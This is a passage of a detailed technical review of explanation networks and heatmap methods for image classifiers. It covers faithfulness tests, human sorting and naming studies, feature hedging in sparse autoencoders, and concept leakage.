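Heatmaps made this way tend to cover every conspicuous object. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, Zhang and colleagues found that the map for "elephant" marked the zebra too. They address this by building an opposite unit, "non-elephant", with all the weights reversed, and subtracting its map. In the example above, the opposite unit gives all its probability to the third unit, so the values passed further down after subtraction are 0.75, 0.25 and −1. Regions that support both units cancel out, and the final map keeps only the values that are still positive. Qi and colleagues use this contrastive version for the x-features because its maps are more detailed and less blurred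 than those of Grad-CAM.

They also scale each heatmap separately, for each x-feature and each photograph. Brightness therefore shows where an x-feature comes from but not how much it contributes. The number above the heatmap is the contribution, vE. The two goldfinch heatmaps can be equally bright even though "golden feather" contributes about four times as much as "red forehead". If a positive x-feature has a negative weight, its bright region counts against the class.

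### Lamps and rectangles

For kitchens, the first x-feature highlighted cupboards and kitchenware, and the second highlighted lamps, which surprised Qi and colleagues. For bedrooms, the first highlighted the bed, as expected, but the second unexpectedly highlighted rectangles in general, such as the corners of picture frames and window frames. A single heatmap for the whole prediction highlighted different objects in different photographs, so a reader would have had trouble finding either pattern.

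Bedrooms often have pictures and windows, and a classifier could well use them. But the corner of a picture frame is a strong edge, and a lamp is often the brightest thing in a room. If the heatmap method marks strong edges regardless of what the classifier does, "rectangles" may describe the photographs rather than what the classifier uses.

### Do the heatmaps follow the classifier or the edges?

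In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, working from the output layer towards the input, and redrawing the maps. A heatmap that explains the prediction should change, because the network can no longer recognise anything. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backprop, another popular method, stayed almost the same. The guided backprop maps looked like plausible explanations, yet they resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a trained network nor training data.

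Adebayo and colleagues didn't test excitation backprop. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) included it in a similar study, *When Explanations Lie*, and explained why such methods fail. Each downward step in excitation backprop multiplies by a matrix without negative entries, so every unit's new value is a blend of the values above it. Repeated blending removes differences. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of a long chain of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which gives the same pattern whatever it starts from. The heatmap then depends on the image and the early layers, and the later layers can only change its overall scale.

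On two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the affected methods produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one. On VGG-16, for example, the maps for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel were practically the same. Sixt and colleagues add that these methods tend to highlight contours, whereas other research had found that image networks are more sensitive to texture. DeepLIFT was the only method of this family to pass their tests. It compares each activation with its value on a reference image and lets positive and negative evidence interact.

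The contrastive version helps because the subtraction introduces negative values at the top. But Sixt and colleagues conclude that the blending continues below that point, and that additional fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive to the class again. Explanation networks add such layers. VGG19 has two fully connected layers below the one that outputs the logits, but there are three below the last step of the encoder. Because Qi and colleagues rescale every map, even a faint remainder after the subtraction would appear at full brightness.

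The x-feature heatmaps still differ from one another, however. The overlap scores reported earlier correspond to a typical correlation between two heatmaps of about 0.41 on birds and 0.23 on rooms. If the heatmaps had blended completely, the correlation would approach 1 or only noise would remain, so they contain some information about which x-feature they belong to. It is less certain what they show within a region, because the heatmaps for wings mostly followed the edges. Classifying birds from the highlighted pixels doesn't settle this, since edges may be enough to identify a bird. Repeating that test with pixels chosen by an edge detector would have been informative.

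A more recent paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), is less critical of this family of methods. It argues that the maps reflect the information the network uses and do not assign scores to the pixels. For one misclassified photograph of sunglasses, maps from successive layers kept the typical features of sunglasses visible but increasingly emphasized the legs and a prominent button. On this reading, a map highlighting the lamps would show that information about lamps reaches the x-feature, but not how much the kitchen score depends on it.

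The Oregon State group came to share these doubts. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes excitation backprop as "not always reliable", even though it scores well at pointing to the object in a picture. Objects are usually the most salient part of a photograph, so a method that marks salient edges would also score well. The group concluded that explanations of a whole category need trustworthy heatmaps for single images, and spent the following years working on better heatmaps.

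I-GOS and iGOS++ search for a mask that changes the classifier's output. If the mask covers the right pixels, removing them should make the class probability fall quickly (the deletion test). Adding only those pixels to a blurred image should make it rise quickly (the insertion test). At high resolution, iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 59 to 72 percent. When applied to a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, it sometimes marked printed characters in the corner of the image. Researchers confirmed that the characters alone could produce a positive diagnosis for some patients, and removing them from the data improved the classifier on new images.

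In the journal paper, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that better heatmaps had become available. They point out that the comparison in their human study was still fair because it used the same heatmap method for the x-features and the main single-heatmap baseline. This supports the comparison, but it doesn't justify the names given to the x-features.

### Sorting gulls and cancer cells

For the human study, Qi and colleagues used the four-class modules for gulls and breast cancer cells, because laypeople find these images hard to tell apart. The gull species were California, herring, slaty-backed and western, and there were 50 images of each species or cell type.

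Thirty people took part in the main study, and more than three quarters had never taken a course in artificial intelligence. They sorted unlabelled images into groups in three stages: without any heatmap, with one heatmap per image for the whole prediction, and with the seven x-feature heatmaps. Each stage had ten gull images and ten cell images. The order of the two heatmap stages was random. In the x-feature stage, participants could switch each heatmap on and off, compare selected images side by side, and read each x-feature's contribution, with positive numbers in red and negative ones in blue.

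The single heatmap might have done badly only because excitation backprop is a weak method, so Qi and colleagues recruited another 14 people and showed them single heatmaps from DeepLIFT instead.

The score was purity, which here means the share of images that carry the most common label in their group. The labels were the species the network predicted, not the true species.

| Average purity | Gulls | Cells |
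|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 56% | 75% |
| Single heatmap, excitation backprop | 62% | 69.6% |
| Single heatmap, DeepLIFT | 57.8% | 69.2% |
| Seven x-feature heatmaps | 72% | 79% |

Qi and colleagues report that the x-features significantly outperformed the single heatmaps on both sets. They also report a significant improvement over no heatmap on gulls. On cells, the difference between the x-features and no heatmap (79 versus 75 percent) was not significant, and the single heatmaps seem to have slightly hurt performance.

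*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports a 28 percent gain in purity on gulls. This is a relative increase, as purity rose from 56 to 72 percent, or 16 percentage points. Compared with the better of the two single heatmaps, the gain is 10 percentage points.

Purity can also be high by chance. When someone divides ten images into four groups at random, some images of the same class end up together, and a group of one image is always pure. The expected purity is between about 54 and 59 percent, depending on how evenly the images are spread over the classes and groups. If participants made four groups, their 56 percent on gulls without heatmaps was no better than guessing. The DeepLIFT result was also within that range, and the other single heatmap was barely above it. Only the x-features raised purity clearly above chance, which makes the gull result more impressive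 than the raw percentages suggest.

The cells were too easy to sort. After a short time, people sorted them almost as well as the network did, though the researchers had expected the task to be difficult for anyone without training in biology. Participants remarked that some cells had obvious outgrowths, whereas the gulls all looked alike. An explanation of this kind can only improve people's performance on a task that they find hard and the network does well.

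It is less clear how the x-features helped with the gulls. Qi and colleagues believe the heatmaps taught participants which parts of a gull to compare, and they may have. But participants also saw the seven contributions, shown as red and blue numbers above the heatmaps, and two images that the network assigns to the same species probably have similar patterns of numbers. Participants could have sorted the images by these patterns without comparing the birds. A stage with the numbers but no heatmaps would have shown how much the heatmaps helped.

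Scoring people's answers against the network's predictions doesn't show whether they understood the network. If the network is usually right, someone who learns to recognise gulls will match its predictions most of the time, whatever they believe about how it works. The study is good evidence that x-features can help people with a difficult visual task, but weaker evidence that people learned how the classifier works.

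### Can people name the x-features?

Qi and colleagues named the goldfinch's x-features themselves. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) tested whether other people could do the same and whether they would agree.

They used modules with five x-features for 12 bird species. To find the x-features that mattered for each photograph, they added up the positive contributions and kept the smallest set of x-features that made up at least 90 percent of the total. If the contributions are 60, 25, 10, 5 and −8, the positive total is 100. The top two reach only 85, so the set contains the top three. On average, a photograph had between 1.2 and 2.9 such x-features, depending on the species.

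Five annotators then saw all these heatmaps for one species at a time, without knowing which x-feature each came from. They grouped the heatmaps that seemed to show the same thing, named each group, and left out any that made no sense to them. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues call the groups visual concepts.

For most species, the annotators left roughly 20 to 40 percent of the heatmaps unnamed. Some of these marked the edge of the photograph or an unclear piece of background. Others were readable but had too few similar heatmaps to form a group. The annotators largely agreed about which to leave out. The largest share of heatmaps was named by all five annotators, and the next largest by none.

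Most photographs had at least one named heatmap. But for most annotators, fewer than half of the photographs had a name for every important x-feature, so a typical explanation would read "throat and something else". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues think this is because one strong x-feature often dominates the prediction and the weaker ones don't produce recognisable heatmaps.

They next checked whether concepts and x-features match, using purity in both directions. Suppose an annotator names ten heatmaps, six "throat" (five from E₁ and one from E₂) and four "forehead" (all from E₁). From concepts to x-features, the purity is 0.9, because nine of the ten heatmaps come from the main x-feature of their concept. This is high even though E₁ mixes two concepts. From x-features to concepts, the purity is 0.6, because only the six "throat" heatmaps carry the most common name for their x-feature.

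| Species | Important x-features per photograph | Purity, concept to x-feature | Purity, x-feature to concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern fulmar | 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Red-winged blackbird | 2.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Green-tailed towhee | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Green jay | 2.93 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Common tern | 2.83 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Averaged over annotators, the first kind of purity ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across the 12 species, and the second from 0.37 to 0.77. The fulmar scored highest partly because most fulmar photographs have only one important x-feature. If nearly all the heatmaps come from the same x-feature, every concept will match it. The species with almost three important x-features per photograph score about 0.6.

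The second direction matters more for anyone who wants to give an x-feature a lasting name. Qi and colleagues had given each of the towhee's x-features one name, but in the naming study, the most common name for a towhee x-feature fitted fewer than half of its named heatmaps. Both measures also exclude the heatmaps that nobody could name, and including them would lower the figures further. It seems safer to look at all of an x-feature's heatmaps before naming it than to rely on one good example, and sometimes safest to give it two names.

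The annotators agreed with one another better than the x-features matched their concepts. For each pair of annotators, 79 percent of the heatmaps that at least one had named were named by both. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues then matched one person's groups to the other's. When each group could match only one other, 78 percent of the shared heatmaps fell into matching groups. When one group could match several, as "wing" might match "open wing" and "body", 91 percent did.

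The names people chose varied more. Matched groups had the same name or a synonym only 57 percent of the time, but in about 98 percent of cases one name at least included the other. For example, one person might name a group "eye" and another "head and wing", perhaps because the first looked only at the brightest spot. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues later repeated the exercise on two recognition tasks in *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (2021) and again found significant agreement.

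Agreement of this kind shows that people see the same things in the heatmaps, but the names they agree on may still describe the classifier incorrectly. If the heatmaps followed edges, for example, five people would agree about the edges. Without agreement, though, there would be no shared explanation to check.

Names also make it possible to summarize the explanations for a whole test set. With one annotator's names, the explanation for 88 percent of the black-capped vireo photographs was "eye." An ornithologist could then ask whether the area around the eye is enough to identify a vireo or the classifier is relying on a shortcut.

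### Why trust is a poor measure

At the end of each stage of the sorting study, participants rated their confidence in their groups. On gulls, the single heatmap and the x-features raised confidence by about the same amount, although purity rose by 6 points with the heatmap and 16 with the x-features. In a final questionnaire, participants significantly preferred the x-features to the single heatmap. In this case, their preference matched the difference in purity, but their confidence ratings did not.

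*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that in many of the group's studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust but didn't improve their predictions of the network's output, and sometimes made them worse. An attractive heatmap can make a network seem reasonable even if the heatmap is wrong. Trust ratings also have no correct value to compare against. An explanation that helps someone understand a bad classifier may lower their trust in it, which would count as a failure in a survey that treats higher trust as success.

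The group suggests asking people to predict what the network will do, which tests what researchers call simulatability. Ideally, people would see several networks of different quality, so that knowing the right answer wouldn't be enough to predict a network's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict what happens when the input changes.

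Heatmaps have done poorly on such tests. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a close relative of excitation backprop, helped people notice some of the features a network is sensitive to but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

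The Oregon State group ran a counterfactual test with a later tool, structured attention graphs. These show several regions of an image that would each be enough for the same prediction, and how the network's confidence changes when patches of those regions are missing. Participants had to predict the network's behaviour on partly covered images. They were right 57 percent of the time without an explanation and 86 percent with the graphs. With heatmaps from Grad-CAM or the group's own I-GOS, they were slightly less accurate than with no explanation, but the difference wasn't significant. So a heatmap that reflects the classifier better doesn't necessarily help people understand it better. DeepLIFT, which passed the tests of Sixt and colleagues, did no better than excitation backprop in the sorting study.

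People took 70 percent longer with the graphs than without an explanation. An earlier version took 140 percent longer and brought no improvement until the designers added arrows pointing to similar images. The seven switchable heatmaps in the sorting study may have slowed people down similarly.

### Recent tests of concept explanations

People have to recognise a concept before they can predict anything from it. *ConEx* (2026) tests recognition with 58 participants, using methods that explain a class by its ten most influential concepts. Participants see an image with one concept highlighted and choose the matching explanation from five candidates of the same class. They also say whether they recognise each concept and describe it in one or two words. The evaluation then checks whether participants describe the same concept in similar words and use different words for different concepts.

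The last comparison would be a useful addition to the naming study, where five x-features that everyone calls "head" would get perfect agreement despite being a poor list of reasons.

Tests with people are expensive, so some researchers now use language models instead. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this practice for text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They gave language models various explanations and asked them to predict a classifier's output. The classifier got half of the test items wrong, so a language model that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 with no explanation at all, which means they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. For a classifier that distinguishes dentists from physicians and surgeons, the average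 scores were equal for two methods, although one described "dentist" with words about teeth and dentistry and the other with words about professors and scholarship.

The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. This resembles the results for gulls and cells, where explanations helped with the task people couldn't already do.

Researchers commonly replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to rely on the explanation. Poché and colleagues showed that this precaution can fail by testing a deliberately empty method, which explains a prediction of "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon". It beat all the other methods because it reveals which label stands for which class. They recommend always including such a baseline and testing on extra examples that the classifier gets wrong.

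Both recommendations would improve the gull study. The baseline would be a stage with only the seven numbers. Using gulls that the network misidentifies would distinguish people who have learned about the network from people who have learned only about gulls, because only the first group could predict the mistakes.

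## Where faithfulness and interpretability conflict

The explanation network is trained to match the classifier's logit, but a reader needs each x-feature to stand for one thing. These aims can conflict in three ways. Separate cues may merge into one x-feature, five x-features may be too few to represent what the layer contains, and the explanation network may match the classifier's outputs without relying on the same cues.

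### Merging alternative cues

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* illustrates merging with six photographs of one category. Cue A appears in photographs 1 to 3 and cue B in photographs 4 to 6, and either cue is enough for the classifier. A reader would want a separate x-feature for each cue, but a single x-feature that means "A or B" is high in all six photographs and predicts the logit perfectly. It also satisfies the pull-away term, which only compares x-features with one another.

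The reconstruction term can encourage this merging, even though A and B probably affect different activations. Suppose the module has two x-features. In the layer, 40 activations respond to A, 40 to B and 400 to an irrelevant cue, such as leaves, that appears in photographs 1, 2 and 4. Each activation is 1 when its cue is present and 0 otherwise.

| What the two x-features represent | Activations rebuilt exactly | Activations with an error of 0.22 | Summed log penalty, q = 10 |
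|---|---|---|---|
| A, and B | 80 | 400 | 468 |
| "A or B", and leaves | 400 | 80 | 94 |

Both modules match the logit, and both have orthogonal x-features if the x-feature for leaves is 1 when leaves are present and −1 when they aren't. The merged module has a much lower loss because merging frees an x-feature to represent the leaves. That x-feature has a weight of zero, so the reader sees only "A or B".

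The shortage of positive examples makes merging even more likely. If an activation equals 4 on half of the target species' photographs and 0 everywhere else, ignoring it adds only 0.40 to the module's loss, compared with 0.69 for an activation that equals 4 on all of them.

Qi and colleagues found a real case of this conflict in the downy woodpecker. Only males have a red spot on the head. The first x-feature's heatmaps mark this spot on males, but on females they mark the stripes on the head and body. The second x-feature marks the body stripes on both sexes, so the two features overlap on females. Qi and colleagues think that training added other cues to the first x-feature because the most useful cue was available only in males.

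The woodpecker differs from the six photographs in that males have stripes too. The first x-feature may therefore mainly detect the red spot and respond only weakly to stripes. Because each heatmap is scaled separately, a weak response to stripes would be hard to see next to a male's red spot but would appear at full brightness on a female. Comparing the feature's contributions for males and females would help settle this. Similar contributions would suggest that the feature detects either a red spot or stripes, while much lower ones for females would suggest that the heatmap exaggerates a weak response.

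*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* calls such cases "quite ubiquitous" in the group's experiments. The group's later work suggests that classifiers can often use alternative cues. For 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the researchers searched a 7 × 7 grid for small regions that preserve at least 90 percent of the classifier's confidence. About 30 percent of the photographs had more than one such region, even when regions could overlap by at most one square. A whole category of photographs probably offers more alternatives than any single photograph.

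A merged x-feature may describe the classifier accurately. The woodpecker logit has to be high for both sexes, so the classifier must combine the red spot with other cues somewhere before the output. If it has already done so at the layer the module reads, "red spot or stripes" is an accurate description, though awkward to name. If it does so later, the module has merged cues that are still separate at that layer.

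### Too few features for the layer

The Oregon State group connects merging to how networks store information. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is efficient for classification but makes the neuron hard to name. An explanation in human terms has to separate these things, and five x-features have little capacity to do so.

Research on sparse autoencoders shows what happens when there are too few features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder with a single feature on artificial data containing two true features. Ideally it would represent one of them and ignore the other. What it learned depended on how the two occurred together:

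| How the second true feature occurs | What the autoencoder's single feature represents |
|---|---|
| Independently of the first | The first only |
| Only together with the first | The first plus about a quarter of the second |
| More often with the first than without it | The first plus some of the second, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Less often with the first than without it | The first minus some of the second |

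Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging and attribute it to the squared reconstruction error, which favours reconstructing several features imperfectly over reconstructing one perfectly. In the second case, the first true feature is present in 25 percent of examples and the second in a fifth of those. Representing only the first gives an average error of 0.050, while the best mixture gives 0.038. An autoencoder with two features learned the true ones when they were merely correlated, so the mixing came from having too few features in the autoencoder.

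They then looked for hedging in autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta language model. They added 64 features to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old features' directions shifted along the new ones. If an old feature had absorbed part of another concept, it should lose that part once the concept has its own feature. In one case, an older feature for "rel", an attribute that often links to style sheets, lost a component when the autoencoder learned a new feature for style sheets in web pages. Hedging was far stronger in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was present at every width up to 65,536.

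An explanation network with five x-features is much narrower than any of these, but the result doesn't carry over directly because the network uses a log penalty, which is meant to favour rebuilding a few activations well over rebuilding many badly. This penalty weakens hedging but doesn't remove it. If each true feature in the example has its own activation and q = 10, the mixture still has a lower penalty than the pure feature (0.33 against 0.41). With q = 1,000, the pure feature has the lower penalty (3.9 against 4.7), although a much fainter mixture would still beat it slightly.

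Hedging also can't fully explain an "A or B" feature. When two cues rarely occur together, reconstruction alone favours a feature that is positive for one and negative for the other. The prediction term favours a feature that is positive for both, because each cue raises the logit.

A nonlinear module can avoid hedging without making its x-features easier to interpret. Suppose an x-feature is 0 when neither of two true features is present, 1 when only the first is present, and 2 when both are. A nonlinear decoder can then recover both exactly, but the x-feature still represents two features, so low reconstruction error is no evidence that each x-feature represents only one.

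Tests in which the true features are known support this. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 true features and trained autoencoders that had only 4,096 features. None recovered the true features perfectly. One design, which selects its features one after another, reconstructed the activations well by exploiting overlap between the true features' directions, without learning the features themselves. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction.

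There is also a limit on how many concepts a few features can represent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of examples and compare it with the set of inputs that activate a neuron. Each neuron has only one such set, so it can't exactly represent two different concepts. If every concept needs its own combination of at most k out of d neurons, the number of concepts is at most

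C(d,1) + C(d,2) + … + C(d,k)

where C(d,j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of d. If the five x-features were simple on-off switches, they could represent five concepts individually, 15 with pairs and 31 with combinations of any size. A concept that depends on a combination would be hard to find in the explanation, because the weighted sum lists each x-feature separately.

Another of their results is that, because its encoder is linear, a standard sparse autoencoder has single neurons that can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. An x-feature doesn't have this restriction, because its encoder can bend the boundary around the examples. This flexibility lets five x-features do so much, but it also makes it harder to know whether the module works the way the classifier does.

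### The same output for different reasons

The module learns its own way to compute the same logit instead of using the classifier's last two layers of weights. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this kind of replacement to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list through quite different steps. Olah is concerned with transcoders, which replace a component of a language model with a sparse approximation, but the concern applies equally to explanation networks.

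Suppose the classifier adds 20 to the logit only when it detects both golden feathers and black wings. Almost every goldfinch photograph shows both. The module could assign 12 to an x-feature that people call "golden feather" and 8 to one they call "black wing". The sum is correct on every ordinary photograph. A reader would expect covering the wings to lower the logit by 8, but the logit would fall by 20. The explanation therefore has high output faithfulness but low causal faithfulness.

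*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a similar failure in a small logical model whose true computation is known. Cross-layer transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, which matches the model's behaviour but hides how the model works. An explanation network always gives its result as a sum, so any interaction between cues must either happen inside the encoder, where the reader can't see it, or be approximated by the sum.

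A good match is weaker evidence for an explanation when the encoder is more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a method that matches a proposed algorithm's steps to parts of a network to test whether the network follows the algorithm. It proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the matching function may be nonlinear and as complicated as necessary. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, and it held on new test data. The paper recommends linear functions where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing the accuracy of the match against the complexity of the function.

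The proof doesn't cover explanation networks, which have to reproduce a logit and don't test a proposed algorithm. A similar control would still be useful. Researchers could give the classifier's last two layers random weights and train a module to predict the resulting meaningless output. If the error were also close to 0.17 after adjusting for the output's range, the original result would mainly show that the encoder is flexible.

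### Information hidden in continuous features

Even a well-chosen name may describe only part of the information in an x-feature. Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-defined concepts, such as "red wing", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. Concept leakage occurs when the concept scores contain information about the class beyond what the concepts provide.

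Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues gave an extreme example with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed all the 4s and 5s and trained a network to score the remaining digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was always no, so the concepts couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network used the two scores to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

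The leak occurs because the scores are continuous. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance contains information about the image's general shape. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction of variation in the images, and that direction alone predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested decorrelation, which resembles the pull-away term. They trained a model on the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". They aligned parts of its representation with the first two concepts and made the parts uncorrelated, but could still predict all three concepts from any one part. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and each part contained more than the single value used to check it. Restricting scores to yes or no doesn't fully solve the problem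 either, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

Leakage varies between models. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept labels between images and retraining. A model that uses only the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. The paper's own model passed, but another design leaked strongly because its final step used class information contained in continuous concept scores.

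X-features have no labels, so in the strict sense they can't leak until someone names them. If a person calls an x-feature "red forehead", the question is whether it tells more about the logit than the presence of a red forehead does. In symbols, this is

I(E; ŷ) > I(C; ŷ)

where E is the x-feature, C the named concept and ŷ the logit, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Some excess is almost certain, because E varies continuously and nothing in the training ties it to the forehead. To measure it, annotators could record how visible and how red the forehead is in each photograph, and researchers could check how much of the x-feature's variation these records explain.

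Not everyone considers leakage harmful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a list of concepts is rarely complete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. In one experiment on the bird dataset that Qi and colleagues used, a model restricted to 22 named concepts had an accuracy of 47.6 percent. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3 percent and predicted the named concepts about equally well. For a typical species, 4.3 of the larger model's five most heavily weighted inputs were also in the restricted model's top five.

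That agreement depended on how the model was trained. One term in its loss measured the class prediction after all 22 concepts had been set to their correct values, which encouraged the model to use them as intended. Without this term, the overlap fell from 4.3 to 2.0. The loss of a sparse reconstruction autoencoder has no equivalent term, because x-features have no correct values.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the named concepts miss and each concept's own information stays in the part of the model that represents it. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that even when these conditions hold almost exactly, correcting a mistaken concept can make the prediction worse by an arbitrarily large amount. The model's final step may have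 learned to interpret the extra information together with the mistake, so it can misread that information when only the mistake is corrected. Training on fully corrected concepts did not reliably prevent harm when people corrected only some of them, as they usually would in practice.

This weakens the argument that a partial explanation of an x-feature is still useful. A partly correct name can help a reader recognise a pattern, but it doesn't justify predicting what would happen if the forehead changed colour, because the x-feature's other contents might change too.

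### Why the reconstruction can't serve as a check

With a standard sparse autoencoder, researchers can replace the layer with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model and see how much the output changes. Given the loss, this test seems unlikely to work for a sparse reconstruction autoencoder, although Qi and colleagues don't discuss this. The loss lets the decoder get many activations badly wrong, and the classifier's later layers need more than the activations it reconstructs well. The logit would therefore probably change a lot even if the x-features were exactly right.

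A less disruptive version would keep the original activations and add only the change the decoder predicts when one x-feature is set to zero. This would avoid most of the damage, but the result would be hard to interpret. An unchanged logit could mean that the x-feature is irrelevant, or that its effect passes through activations the decoder never learned to reconstruct.

A more promising test would be to change some of the 4,096 activations that feed both the module and the classifier's remaining layers, for instance by copying values from another photograph, and compare the two resulting logits without using the decoder. If the logits move together, the module responds to changes as the classifier does, at least for changes of that kind. If they agree only on unaltered photographs, the module has learned a different computation. The test would evaluate the module as a whole, so the names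 of the x-features would still need separate tests.

Qi and colleagues left causality to future work. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* later concluded that any visual explanation needs "a causal relationship with the actual deep network classification". The group pursued this through I-GOS and iGOS++.

### Which conflicts could a better loss remove?

A defender of the method could reply that a merged x-feature only looks merged to people. Zhang and colleagues make this precise by treating the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a concept in its own right, so a neuron has several meanings only relative to a human vocabulary. They also cite Cammarata's (2026) argument that neurons that seem to have several meanings often detect a single coherent pattern. The reply fits the group's original reason for avoiding human concepts.

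The reply is plausible for some cases, but without a test it could excuse any incoherent x-feature. For the woodpecker, researchers could look for the activations that respond to the red spot and those that respond to stripes, then swap one pattern for the other. If the classifier's later layers react the same way to both, the classifier treats them as one thing and the x-feature correctly combines them. If the later layers react differently, the module introduced the merging.

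Another point in the method's favour is that making the x-features distinct barely reduced output faithfulness, since the full method matched the bird logits almost as closely as the prediction-only baseline. A large reduction was unlikely, however, because one x-feature is enough for the prediction. The experiments also didn't measure how much making the x-features pure would reduce faithfulness, since the training loss doesn't require purity. For example, the woodpecker module could match its logit very well with the red spot and the stripes merged into one x-feature.

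People can partly fix an x-feature that mixes cues by naming the cues separately. The Oregon State researchers asked people to group the heatmaps because cues were difficult to separate automatically, and an annotator can give the woodpecker's first x-feature one name for males and another for females. This works best when the cues never occur together, because the whole contribution then belongs to whichever cue is visible. If both are visible, one number covers both, and a person can't tell from the heatmap how to divide it. Annotators also can't recover information that the heatmap doesn't show.

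Merging is therefore partly caused by the loss. None of its terms rewards x-features that each stand for one thing, and the reconstruction term can reward x-features that combine several. Labels for the sexes, or a penalty that allows only a few x-features to be active on each photograph, might separate the red spot from the stripes. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* suggests emphasizing purity strongly but warns that it is extremely hard to measure automatically. Two photographs that show the same thing to a person can be far apart in both pixels and activations, so a simple measure of distance isn't enough.

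The limited number of x-features creates a conflict that no loss can remove. If a classifier recognises a category by eight alternative cues, a module with five x-features has to merge some cues or leave them out. Adding x-features would help, but it would make the explanation longer. The conflict is milder for a category with a few constant cues, which may be why the goldfinch makes a better example than the woodpecker.

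The module can match the classifier's outputs without computing them the same way because it is trained only on ordinary photographs. Any two computations that agree on those photographs have the same prediction loss, however different they are. Training the module on altered activations as well, and penalising it when its logit doesn't follow the classifier's, would rule out many wrong computations. A simpler encoder would also hide less computation, but the Lasso results suggest that a very simple one would no longer match the classifier closely. Neither change would ensure that people name an x-feature correctly.

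## Later methods that extract concepts while preserving predictions

A sparse reconstruction autoencoder computes the logit with its own encoder and a weighted sum, so researchers cannot switch off an x-feature inside the classifier. Most later methods instead rebuild the hidden layer from concepts and run the model's remaining layers on the result. A researcher can then delete a concept, rerun those layers and see whether the prediction changes. This test only works if the rebuilt layer, before any concept is deleted, leads to the same prediction as the original, and the methods differ mainly in how they achieve that.

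### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) asked whether a set of concepts is sufficient to recover a model's predictions, a property they call completeness. Each concept is a direction in the hidden layer. Its score for a patch of an image is the dot product of that direction with the patch's activations, with low values set to zero. A small network with 500 hidden units maps the scores back to activations, and the model's remaining layers turn these into a prediction. The completeness score is:

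completeness = (accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

If a two-class model is right 90 percent of the time and the concept scores give 80 percent, completeness is 30/40, or 0.75, because both accuracies are measured above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Training adjusts the directions and the small network together to make the correct labels as likely as possible. Two further terms in the training objective keep each concept close to its most similar image patches and different from the other concepts.

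The score measures accuracy on the correct labels rather than agreement with the model. A model and its concept-based version could both be 90 percent accurate, which gives a completeness of 1, and still disagree on 20 percent of the images. The small network is also nonlinear, so a high score is weak evidence that the model uses the concepts in the same way.

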